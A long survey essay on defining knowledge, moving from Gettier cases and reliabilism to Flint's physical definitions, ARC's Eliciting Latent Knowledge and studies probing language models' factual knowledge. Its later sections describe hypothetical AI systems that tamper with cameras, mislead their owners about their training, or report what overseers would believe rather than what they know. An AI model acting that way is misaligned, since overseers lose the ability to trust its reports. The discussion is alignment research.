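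Williamson, in *Where Did It Come From?*, also calls the story about Plato a "legend" and connects the change with modern science. Philosophers and scientists had been certain that space obeys Euclid's geometry. When they turned out to be wrong, requiring justification to guarantee truth began to seem too strict. Ayer, Woozley and Malcolm also worried that if knowledge has to be infallible, people know almost nothing. Williamson thinks philosophers overreacted, because the mistake about space shows only that people can think they know something when they don't.

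### Gettier's two cases

Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) makes two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q on that basis, then that person is also justified in believing Q.

In the case of the ten coins, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either of these things.

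In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a lift while driving a Ford. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. He picks Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk at random and, for each place, constructs the statement that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is there. An either–or statement is true if one half of it is, so all three follow from the belief that Jones owns a Ford, and Smith accepts them all. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

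| | The ten coins | Brown in Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith's conclusion** | The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket | Either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona |
| **Truth** | Met, because Smith will get the job and has ten coins | Met, because Brown is in Barcelona |
| **Belief** | Met, because Smith accepts what he has deduced | Met in the same way |
| **Justification** | Met by the president's assurance and the count of Jones's coins | Met by the evidence about Jones's car |
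| **Luck** | Smith happens to have as many coins as Jones | Smith happens to have picked the right city |

Most philosophers agree with Gettier that Smith doesn't know either conclusion, since his evidence has nothing to do with what makes them true. Stephen Hetherington is one of the few who disagree. He thinks that people in Smith's position do know, but only barely, and that other philosophers mistake nearly failing to know for failing to know.

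### A recipe for counterexamples

Such cases are much older than Gettier's paper. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described thirsty travellers, in about 770, who take a mirage for water, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. In the fourteenth century, Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running, takes him for Socrates, and so believes that Socrates is running. Socrates is indeed running, but in Rome. (Dutant argues that if justified true belief had been the traditional definition, somebody in the West would have noticed the counterexamples before the twentieth century. Peter's case weakens that argument a little.)

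Turri's *In Gettier's wake* describes two ways to construct more Gettier cases. In Richard Feldman's, someone with a justified false belief deduces from it something that happens to be true. Linda Zagzebski's method, which needs no deduction, starts with a well-justified belief, adds bad luck that would normally make it false, and then adds good luck that makes it true after all. For example, Mary, whose eyesight is good, looks into the living room and believes that her husband is there. She is actually looking at his brother, who closely resembles him, but her husband is also in the room, where she hasn't seen him.

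Zagzebski concluded from this that adding a fourth condition to justified true belief will not work unless that condition excludes false beliefs by itself. If a justified false belief can meet the condition, one can change the details of the case so that the belief is true by luck. The belief then meets all four conditions but is not knowledge.

A philosopher could also block the recipe's first step by insisting that justification guarantees truth, which would rule out justified false beliefs. But Turri points out that people's evidence about the outside world, the past and the future hardly ever guarantees truth, so this requirement brings back the worry that they know almost nothing.

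### No false premises, reliability and tracking

Smith reasons from a falsehood in both of Gettier's cases, so an obvious repair was to add a fourth clause: S did not infer the belief that p from anything false. This clause turned out to be too weak. James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a robot dog, but a real dog is hiding a few feet away. His belief is true and justified, and he didn't infer it from anything, but he doesn't know that there is a dog in the field. The clause is also too strong. Turri describes a man who sees an ultramarine dress, takes it to be indigo, and concludes that it isn't scarlet. He has reasoned from a falsehood, but surely he knows that the dress isn't scarlet.

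Alvin Goldman looked instead at how the belief came about. In 1979 he proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs, and if no other reliable process available to the person would have stopped them from believing it had they used it. Knowledge then requires a true belief justified in this way.

Goldman had already published the case, invented by Carl Ginet, that now causes reliabilists the most trouble. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road. By luck he looks at the only real barn in the county and believes that he sees a barn. Most philosophers judge that he doesn't know this, although his eyesight is reliable. A reliabilist might answer that the relevant process is identifying barns from the road in that county, which usually produces false beliefs, rather than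 eyesight in general. But then reliabilism's verdict depends on how one describes the process, and the process behind any belief fits many descriptions. Oliveira's *Externalism About Knowledge* lists this "generality problem" as one of the two central challenges to reliabilism.

In 1981 Robert Nozick did without justification altogether. In his account, S knows that p when p is true, S believes that p, and two conditionals hold:

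- if p weren't true, S wouldn't believe that p;
- if p were true, S would believe that p.

Nozick meant the second conditional to cover situations close to the actual one, so that if things had gone a little differently and p had still been true, S would still have believed it. If it covered only the actual situation, it would add nothing, since p is true and S does believe it. A person who meets both conditions tracks the truth about p. Smith doesn't track it in the ten-coins case, because if there had been nine coins in his pocket, his conclusion would have been false and he would still have believed it.

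In Saul Kripke's version of the barn case, all the façades in Henry's county are green, the real barns are red, and Henry is looking at a real one. If there had been no red barn in front of him, he would not have believed that there was one, because at most he would have seen a green façade. But if there had been no barn at all, he might have taken a green façade for a barn. The strange result is that he tracks the fact that there is a *red barn* in front of him but not the fact that there is a *barn*. Nozick was prepared to accept gaps of this kind. He thought that people know they have hands but do not know that they aren't the handless victims of a deceiving demon, a combination that Keith DeRose called "abominable". Necessary truths are a further difficulty. Eighty-four could not have been prime, so it makes little sense to ask what someone would have believed if it had been.

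### Justification that the believer cannot see

Goldman and Nozick both made knowledge depend on something the knower may be unable to detect, and epistemologists call such views externalist. Internalists hold that justification depends only on the believer's own mind, and many add that the believer must be able to find what justifies the belief by reflection. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for instance, hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, and they count only the person's own mental states as evidence. For an externalist, it can be enough that the belief is connected with the truth in the right way, even if the believer has no assurance of this.

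Laurence BonJour's counterexample to externalism is a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, but from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch, and many people would say that he should not hold it. Fred Dretske argued in the opposite direction. He asked what an animal that inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, and acts on them successfully, would gain from a justification for thinking that its beliefs are reliable. "Who needs it, and why?" he wrote. He wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things, as people commonly say they do.

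These examples conflict less directly than they seem to. It sounds odd to say that a frog's beliefs are justified, but less odd to say that it knows where the fly is. So an externalist could agree with BonJour that the clairvoyant's belief is not justified, but still say that the clairvoyant knows where the President is. Nozick took this kind of position when he dropped justification from the definition.

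Dutant explains the split between internalists and externalists as the break-up of an older view. If knowledge had always required a mark that guarantees truth and that the knower can recognise, philosophers who wanted to avoid scepticism could drop either condition. Internalists kept recognition and settled for evidence that makes the truth likely. Externalists kept the guarantee but no longer required the knower to recognise it. This description of externalism fits Nozick better than Goldman, because a belief that tracks the truth cannot be false, whereas a reliable process can produce false beliefs.

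### Intellectual virtue, mere true belief and knowledge first

Another response was to require that the person reach the truth through thinking well, since someone can think well and just happen to be right. Zagzebski's version requires an act of intellectual virtue. The person acts from the motive of a virtue such as intellectual carefulness, does what someone with that virtue would probably do in the situation, achieves what the motive aims at, and gains a true belief through these features of the act. Smith reasons carefully, but his belief is true because of a coincidence about coins, so he doesn't know. Zagzebski's own recipe for counterexamples can't work in its usual way here, because nobody can meet the condition with a false belief.

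The case of Henry and the barn is still difficult for this approach, because Henry gets his true belief by looking properly at a real barn. Ernest Sosa, who defines knowledge as true belief that manifests the believer's skill, accepts that Henry knows there is a barn and says Henry lacks only a higher, reflective kind of knowledge. Zagzebski's requirement about motives also makes it hard to see how Dretske's dog could know anything.

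Crispin Sartwell argued in the early 1990s that all these conditions are unnecessary because knowledge is simply true belief. He reasoned that knowledge is the goal of inquiry and that the goal of inquiry is true belief. Most philosophers object that people also want justification for what they believe. Sartwell agrees, but says they want it only as a sign that their beliefs are true. Ordinary speech sometimes supports him. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want to count the right answers. But his view also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so it implies that Lena knows all the distances between the five towns, although she only dreamed their positions.

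Williamson concludes from the failed definitions that knowledge has no definition in terms of belief and doesn't need one. Even as a student, he saw a depressing pattern in which each proposed definition met a counterexample and was replaced by a more complicated one. He argues that people would hardly be able to use the word "know" if they carried such "ramshackle definitions" in their heads. In his knowledge-first view, knowing is the most general mental state that a person can be in only towards a truth. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific states of this kind, so anyone who sees or remembers that something is the case also knows it. He also explains evidence in terms of knowledge, rather than the other way round, by saying that a person's evidence is everything they know.

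Part of Williamson's case is that other notions depend on knowledge. To discriminate between two rods by length, for example, is to come to know that their lengths differ. If the rods are equally long, nobody can discriminate between them by length, though someone may think they have. Rational belief can't replace knowledge in this definition, because a person could rationally but falsely believe that the lengths differ. One could also require the belief to be true, but Williamson regards such repairs to a definition as a warning sign.

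The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the analysis of knowledge says there is no very straightforward argument for putting knowledge first, and that the case for doing so rests mostly on how well the approach works. Part of this approach is Williamson's claim that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Juan Comesaña tests this claim by imagining a host who doesn't want Michael to find a Halloween party. Judy gives every guest correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party. A guest who almost dressed as Michael gets the directions from Judy. Comesaña thinks this guest knows where the party is, even though he could very easily have ended up with a false belief. Williamson can reply that the case in which the guest wears the costume isn't similar enough to count. But he grants that one may have to decide whether a person knows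 something before deciding which cases are similar, so his principle will not settle disputed cases like this one.

### What a reliable belief leaves out

Externalism brings the epistemic and ontological senses of knowing closer together. People can grasp a city's layout without being able to defend it, and externalism allows them to know a fact without being able to give reasons for it. Reliability and tracking are relations between a believer and the world, and like the accuracy of a mental map, they don't have to be open to reflection. Zagzebski describes the true belief in her definition as "cognitive contact with reality", and Williamson notes that philosophers have often modelled knowing on seeing an object. Moss thinks that knowing a fact is like knowing a person, and could agree with both of them.

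But all these conditions apply to one proposition at a time. Suppose a survey office now sends Ruth a corrected table of her ten distances whenever a town moves. Each of her beliefs then comes from a reliable process, and each tracks the truth, because if a distance had been different, the office would have told her. Goldman and Nozick would both have to say that she knows all ten distances. Yet she may never have noticed that B lies between A and C. This may be just another fact for her to learn, as someone who reduces knowledge of things to knowledge of facts can reply, but the definitions don't require her to learn it in order to know the distances.

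The difference matters when the source makes a mistake. Suppose the office misprints the distance from A to C as 12 kilometres instead of 9. Ruth trusts the table because it is nearly always right, which gives her no way to tell that an entry is wrong, let alone which one. A reader who understands that the towns lie in a row can find the error from the table alone. The distances from A to B and from B to C are 4 and 5 kilometres, which add up to 9, not 12. When the reader checks the other sums in the same way, every one that fails includes A–C, so that entry must be the wrong one.

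Separate pieces of knowledge may not even add up to knowledge of the whole table. Turri supposes for the sake of argument that a true belief is justified well enough for knowledge if its probability, given the evidence, is at least 0.9. Two independent beliefs at that level have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. If ten different people had measured Ruth's ten distances and their errors were independent, the probability that the whole table was right would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. She could know each distance and be far from knowing that the table as a whole was correct. (Gettier's own cases avoid this difficulty. Smith deduces each conclusion from a single premise, and whatever follows from a premise is at least as probable as the premise.)

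A person can also have an accurate picture of a road's layout without clearly knowing the distances. Suppose that Omar, who can picture the whole road, learned it from a map he bought at a market stall. The stall sells dozens of maps of the road, all invented except one drawn by a surveyor, which Omar picked by luck. Anyone who denies that Henry knows he is looking at a barn should also deny that Omar knows it is 11 kilometres from B to D. Yet Omar's picture of the road is accurate, it derives from the road itself, and he can use it to plan a journey or spot a misprint. Moss, who thinks that people can know a fact through a window they were lucky to find, would say that Omar knows both the road and the distances.

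## Knowledge as something a physical system contains, 1943 to 2021

Philosophers before and after Gettier proposed definitions of knowledge that start with a person who believes something and specify what else that person needs to know it. Someone who examines an unfamiliar machine or an animal's brain has to start with a physical object and find out whether it contains any knowledge, perhaps before they can say whether it is the kind of thing that has beliefs.

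### Models, books and signals

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an animal carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world, which lets it try out possible actions and react to events before they happen. He meant a physical system whose parts relate to one another much as the parts of the process it imitates do, which is now often called a structure-preserving representation. The model need not look like what it imitates. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine that uses pulleys to add up several regular oscillations and trace the height of the tide at a port. Using a model takes three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into outside events. An engineer who designs a bridge does this on paper, and Craik thought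 that nerve cells could do it too.

In "Epistemology without a knowing subject", a lecture from 1967, Karl Popper distinguished physical things and mental states from a third realm, which contains theories, problems and arguments. He asked his audience to imagine that all machines and tools are gone, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but that the libraries survive and people can still learn from them. He argued that civilisation could recover, but that it would take thousands of years if the libraries were gone too. Popper concluded that books contain "knowledge without a knower". He would even count a table of logarithms printed by a computer and never read as knowledge, because somebody could read it. Knowledge for Popper still consists of propositions, as in the epistemic sense, but nobody has to believe them. They don't have to be true either, since he regarded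 all scientific knowledge as conjecture.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to build a machine that could decide what to do by reasoning about its situation, so they had to choose a form in which to store what it knew. In a 1969 paper on the philosophical problems of artificial intelligence, they called a representation metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of the world as particles and forces might qualify. They called a representation *epistemologically* adequate for a person or machine if it can in practice express the facts that the person or machine actually has. The particle description fails this test. It contradicts nothing about John, but someone who has learned only that John is at home can't write that down as a list of particle positions. (They added a third kind, heuristic adequacy, for representations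 that can also express the reasoning used to solve a problem.)

Fred Dretske, who wanted his account to allow that his dog knew things, again made belief a requirement for knowledge but treated information as independent of anyone's mind. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so, given what the receiver already knows, is 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it. A person knows that something is so when the information that it is so causes or sustains their belief. Tree rings carried information about the age of trees long before anyone counted them, but on this account the tree knows nothing, because it has no beliefs. Dretske's standard is stricter than the reliabilist's, which requires only a process that usually produces true beliefs. He insisted on a probability of 1 because, with any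 lower threshold, two independent messages could each carry their information while the pair did not, much as Ruth could know each distance without knowing the whole table. Critics doubted that any real signal is so dependable. Dretske replied that receivers can treat some conditions as fixed, such as the wiring of a doorbell, when they work out what the ringing means.

### Knowledge in a shipping container

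Forty years later, in *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) made another attempt to describe knowledge without referring to a believer. Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, imagined a sealed shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about. He asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of the container, and how anyone could test that claim.

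Flint's reasons were practical. Machine learning can produce systems whose workings nobody designed or understands, and an owner might want to switch off a robot vacuum cleaner that had built up a detailed picture of human psychology. Relying on the machine's own answers might be unsafe, because a system that had learned enough about its own training could give misleading ones. Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) therefore requires a definition of knowledge that applies to a region of space without assuming that it contains an agent or a computer. Everything that steers the future towards goals must also satisfy the definition. Flint had read some of the philosophical literature on knowledge and found it disappointing, partly because it assumed that there are subjects who have beliefs.

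He considered four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

### Resemblance

On the first definition, knowledge accumulates in a region when the region increasingly resembles the world around it. If a ship's chart matches the coast better each week, knowledge is accumulating on the ship. Flint suggested ways to measure this, such as checking whether the brightness of each point on a street map helps predict the brightness of the same place seen from above, or comparing the positions of figurines on a military planning table with the positions of real buildings.

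However, the ship could keep its chart in a computer. The memory cells would still depend on the shape of the coast, but they wouldn't look like it, just as Craik's tide predictor doesn't look like a tide. Nobody could recognise the coast by inspecting the memory at a single moment.

A definition based on resemblance could follow Craik and require matching relations instead of a matching appearance, but it would have to say which relations count. In a 1928 criticism of Russell, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that this requirement is almost empty if any relations will do, because a collection of things can be given any structure for which it has enough members. Someone free to pair pieces of gravel with stretches of coast however they like can find the coastline in a bucket of gravel. The tide predictor avoids this problem because its relations are causal, in that one pulley moves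 the next. Looking at a system at a single moment doesn't reveal which relations count.

### Mutual information

Flint next compared the region with its surroundings over many possible arrangements of the container. Suppose a computer with a camera is programmed to find an object and store its location. If someone sets up the container many times with the object in different places, the final state of the memory will vary with the object's position, whatever code the computer uses to store it.

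Mutual information measures how strongly two things depend on each other in this way. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For something that can be in several states x, each with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If they are independent, the joint entropy is just the sum of the separate ones, and the mutual information is zero.

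For example, take a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a memory cell that copies its position but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Cell reads "on" | Cell reads "off" |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch on** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Switch off** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The switch has an entropy of 1 bit and so does the cell. The pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47, or about 0.53 bits. (Dretske would say that the cell doesn't carry the information that the switch is on, because the probability of that, when the cell reads "on", is only 0.9.)

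This calculation doesn't depend on the cell being part of a computer. A patch of rock near the switch would also carry 0.53 bits if it were darker or lighter with the same probabilities. Flint's counterexample is a rock orbiting the Earth. Light reflected from the planet disturbs the rock's electrons and chemical bonds, giving it an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs, but Flint didn't think this amounts to knowledge. Dretske can agree because nothing in the rock causes a belief, but Flint couldn't give that reason because he had refused to assume a believer.

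One possible defence is that noise destroys most of the rock's information. Suppose stray light reverses the patch half the time, at random. Then the patch alone carries no information about the switch. But someone with a full record of the stray light could still work out the switch's position from the patch, so how much information the patch carries depends on what else is known, not only on the rock.

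Mutual information also has a problem with self-knowledge. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor seems to be learning something. But everything has complete mutual information with itself from the start, so the measure can't increase as the computer draws the diagram, and it implies that even a rock has complete knowledge of itself.

Mutual information also doesn't measure the difference between Ruth and Omar. His mental map contains at most one bit more about the road than her table does, which is which end is west, and that bit isn't why he finds it easier to plan a journey.

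### Digital abstraction layers

The information in the rock is hard for anything to use, whereas a computer's memory is built so that the rest of the machine can read it. Flint tried to capture this difference with what he called a digital abstraction layer, a way of sorting a system's detailed physical states into groups so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in countless ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into "high" and "low", and can work out what the computer will do next without knowing anything finer. DNA also has such a layer, in which arrangements of atoms fall into four bases, each carrying two bits. Most ways of sorting states are useless for prediction; for example, nobody could predict a program's next step from whether the computer contains an odd or even number of electrons.

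Under the third definition, knowledge accumulates when the mutual information between the states of such a layer and the detailed physical state of the whole system increases. The definition covers brains, genomes and computers, but not the marks that light leaves on a rock.

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a post by Flint, proposed this definition, and a reader found a technical problem with it. The whole system includes the layer, so its detailed state determines the layer's state, and the mutual information between the two is just the layer's entropy. A hard disk that filled with coin tosses would therefore gain at least as much "knowledge" as one that filled with observations. Flint had hoped the definition would solve the problem of self-knowledge, but he agreed that it didn't. Comparing the layer only with the world *outside* the region would solve the coin-toss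 problem, but it would exclude self-knowledge by fiat.

Flint's own counterexample still applies after that change. A video camera that records everything stores far more information about its surroundings than a person, who forgets most of what they see but forms a model of it and acts on the model. Calculation on a recording alone cannot increase its mutual information with the scene, and replacing hours of video with a compact model of how the people in it behave would usually reduce that information. Yet Flint would be much more worried by a vacuum cleaner that had derived such a model than by one that had only stored the video.

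This is the most instructive of his four failures because it shows that learning often consists of discarding information and reorganising the rest, so no measure of how much information there is will identify it. Information still seems necessary, as he pointed out, because nothing can come to know about a thing that has had no effect on it.

### Precipitation of action

The vacuum cleaner's model matters because of what the machine could do with it, so the remaining possibility was to define knowledge by its effect on action. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) begins with a computer that must send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At first, it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it collects observations, it settles on one position, and by the time it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is there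 and fail otherwise.

On this view, knowledge makes a system more sensitive to how the world is. This sounds odd because learning usually seems to make people more flexible. Flint replies with the example of someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. They can now cope with far more situations, but they would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers.

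He turned this into a test. You let a system run in one environment for a while, then suddenly move it to another and compare its performance there with how it would have done if it had been there from the start. You repeat this with many similar environments. The more the move harms the system's performance, the more knowledge it had accumulated.

Flint applied the test to three go-karts approaching a right-hand bend, which somebody swaps for a left-hand bend at the last moment:

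- One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the bend and plans its turn. It has already begun to turn right, so it takes the new bend badly, and it counts as having knowledge.
- Another drives straight ahead until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to it.
- A third drives in the same clumsy way but records everything on a hard disk. The swap makes no difference to this one either, so the test handles the case of the video camera correctly.

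The definition fails in the case of a sailing ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, but which sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depends on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board. But anyone who had visited the ship could have watched the map take shape, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because of what happened later.

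The test also passes things that are closely adapted to an environment but don't represent it. After one person has worn a leather shoe for a year, it fits a second person worse than if the second person had worn it from the start, but the shoe doesn't know anything about feet. The bus driver who knows his route only by habit would also pass, because he would do badly on a rearranged road.

Two readers suggested ways to deal with the ship. Charlie Steiner thought that people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone to be around who can read maps. If so, a physical theory would have to model the potential readers as well as the map. The other reader, johnswentworth, borrowed from economics the idea that information expands what an agent *can* do. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. Given a note whose wording depends on the kind of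 iron, he can treat them differently, whether or not he chooses to. By that standard, the map was valuable as soon as the crew could steer by it. But if possible uses count, the rock becomes a problem again, because a sufficiently powerful intelligence might be able to do a great deal with the information in it.

### Whether the rock knows anything

Some readers accepted the conclusion Flint had treated as absurd. A commenter called duck_master argued that mutual information is basically the right definition of knowledge, and that the rock does hold knowledge of human affairs when considered as a quantum object. At an everyday scale, it holds only rougher knowledge, such as what it is made of and where its biggest cracks came from. Another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. duck_master replied that an object can't lack knowledge altogether, but can lack knowledge of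 a particular fact if nothing connects it with that fact.

This position is consistent, but it doesn't help the owner of the vacuum cleaner. Light from the household falls on the machine from the day it is unpacked, so the machine would hold knowledge about the people there even if its memory were empty. Flint answered that he was looking for something "both informative and action-ready", and admitted that this might stretch the ordinary meaning of "knowledge".

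Flint found it hard to say what makes information ready for action. duck_master proposed that the representation has to be simple enough to use. If a computer stores its observations only in encrypted form, for instance, nobody can act on them without breaking the encryption. Flint replied with two ways of storing knowledge about the moon. Someone could carve the moon's path over many nights into a piece of wood, which would be a very simple record. A textbook on Newtonian mechanics, stored as a computer file, is much more complicated but far more useful to someone who wants to get something done.

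Chris_Leong argued that whether a collection of particles represents anything depends on an interpreter, as a message depends on its code, and doubted that anyone could define knowledge without reference to a goal. Popper's unread book of logarithms similarly counts as knowledge only because somebody could read it. Flint agreed that knowledge exists relative to a goal, but he didn't think it could be entirely a matter of interpretation. He argued that an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe, and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it, surely differs in some objective way from an ordinary rock from space.

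Chris_Leong's view is less discouraging for the practical question than it sounds, because a machine comes with its own interpreter. The parts that steer the vacuum cleaner either can or can't use what its memory contains. That is an objective fact about the machine, and it explains why the same pattern could be knowledge in one machine and only an imprint in another. It doesn't explain the alien artefact, because the artefact doesn't do anything with its inscription.

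### Eliciting latent knowledge

At the end of 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, published a problem that starts from the same worry, without first defining knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving machinery. Its main component is a predictor, which takes video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

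Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks good even though the diamond is gone. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account. This information is latent, meaning that the predictor holds it internally but its output doesn't reveal it. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal computations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

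The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe about it. Their answers are the same whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when someone has fooled the camera. If the people who supply the training answers ever make mistakes, the human simulator will score better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

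Translation is difficult because the predictor may not describe the world in terms of diamonds. A person might track one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this case, since one only has to find a point where there is a diamond and see which of the person's categories it falls into. But the predictor might reason about fundamental fields, or predict human affairs from principles about how ideas spread, without reference to individual people. ARC worried most about messy differences that don't fit any such description, and called learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

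In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes made a distinction that applies here. The predictor's model may be metaphysically adequate, in that the world could be that way, but not epistemologically adequate for the people asking the questions, because they can't express what they want to know in its terms. In terms of the two senses of knowing, the predictor may contain an excellent representation of the vault without containing anything that corresponds to the proposition that the diamond is on the pedestal.

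Christiano and colleagues argue that penalising complicated reporters won't always favour the translator. A translator needs only a sort of dictionary, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model grows, and the model of a person stays the same size, so eventually the simulator is simpler. Penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation doesn't work either. A robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only later decide whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate, so a bad reporter could get its answer from an earlier stage of the computation than a translator could.

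Sometimes it isn't clear what a correct translation would be. Suppose an AI's model of flu involves viruses, but its questioners think miasma, or bad air, causes it. Ten people fall ill after a party, and somebody asks whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would like the answer to be yes, because something real in the room caused the pattern of illness that the questioners attribute to miasma. If a poisoner had made all ten ill, the answer should be no. They treat this as a borderline case and don't expect a solution to handle it. But it shows that a good translation between two models can require saying yes to a sentence that is strictly false, which no definition of knowledge as true belief would allow.

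The authors had no precise definition of what the predictor "knows" and left the final decision to human judgement. Their clearest sign of knowledge was a model that correctly predicts an event's observable effects while its reporter denies that the event took place. They hoped to make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why it was hard.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that one family of solutions can't be guaranteed to work. They represent an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. An answer is *honest* if it gives the most probable value according to the AI's model, and *truthful* if it gives the correct value. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine,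 so they can't check the AI's answers about it and can only reward those that match their own best guess.

If the developers make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI that training produces will simulate their judgements. Even if they make no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations, a training method that selects only for good performance may still produce an AI that simulates their judgements. Rewarding good behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that also look at what happens inside the AI. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem would remain even if nobody had to translate the AI's variables into the developers'.

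### Telling a belief from another representation

Even a reporter that learned to translate could still go wrong, because a system can represent things it doesn't believe. To predict a burglary, the predictor may need to represent where the thief and the guard each think the diamond is. It might even represent what another advanced AI with access to the same sensors would conclude. That last representation would agree with the predictor's own view nearly all the time, so a reporter could learn to read it instead, give perfect answers throughout training, and then be wrong in some unusual case where the two differ.

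The predictor might also have no single estimate, only those of its many specialised parts. Any overall estimate would then be some combination of theirs, and a reporter might learn to read just one part that is usually right. This would be like finding out what a parliament thinks by always asking the member who most often votes with the majority.

Other beliefs of the predictor may have no representation of their own, so a reporter might have to infer them from what the predictor represents explicitly. Film viewers do the same when they work out from what they see how much time has passed between two scenes. The danger is that the reporter would make up whatever fits.

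Defining a system's beliefs as the representations it relies on, which resembles Flint's idea of readiness for action, would count the thief's beliefs as the predictor's own, because the predictor relies on its representation of them to predict where the thief will go. A representation of the diamond's location is the predictor's own belief only if the predictor uses it to predict what will happen to the diamond, and not just what the thief will do. Researchers who try to read beliefs from the inside of a language model have to make the same distinction, because the text it is trained on contains many people's mistaken beliefs.

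## Testing which facts a language model knows, 2019 to 2026

Researchers usually test what a language model knows by asking it questions and marking its answers, without looking inside it for anything like a belief. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, stated the rule behind many early tests, which is that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word in a sentence stating that fact. By this rule, a model knows where Dante was born if it completes "Dante was born in ___" with "Florence".

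### Filling in the blank

Petroni and colleagues made thousands of these sentences from databases and tested six models on them. The best was BERT-large, which Google had trained to restore hidden words in passages from Wikipedia and books. Its first choice was right for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a large public database, and the right word was among its first ten choices about 60% of the time. It did best on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, where its first choice was right 74.5% of the time.

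This measure can understate or overstate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues wrote only one sentence pattern for each kind of fact, and a model that failed on it might have succeeded with another, so they called their results a lower bound. But a model can get an answer right just by learning which words tend to occur together. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, a close second, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. Someone who could tell only that the name was Italian might have made the same list.

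Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how wording affects a model's answers. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both be completed with the same television network. They made the task easier by limiting the models' choices to possible answers for each relation. BERT-large was right 48.1% of the time with the original wording. It got 65.7% of the facts right with at least one wording, but only 29.5% with every wording. The share of these facts that BERT-large can be said to know therefore depends on how many wordings it must get right.

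Consistent answers alone do not show that a model knows the facts. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent, but it was right 23.1% of the time.

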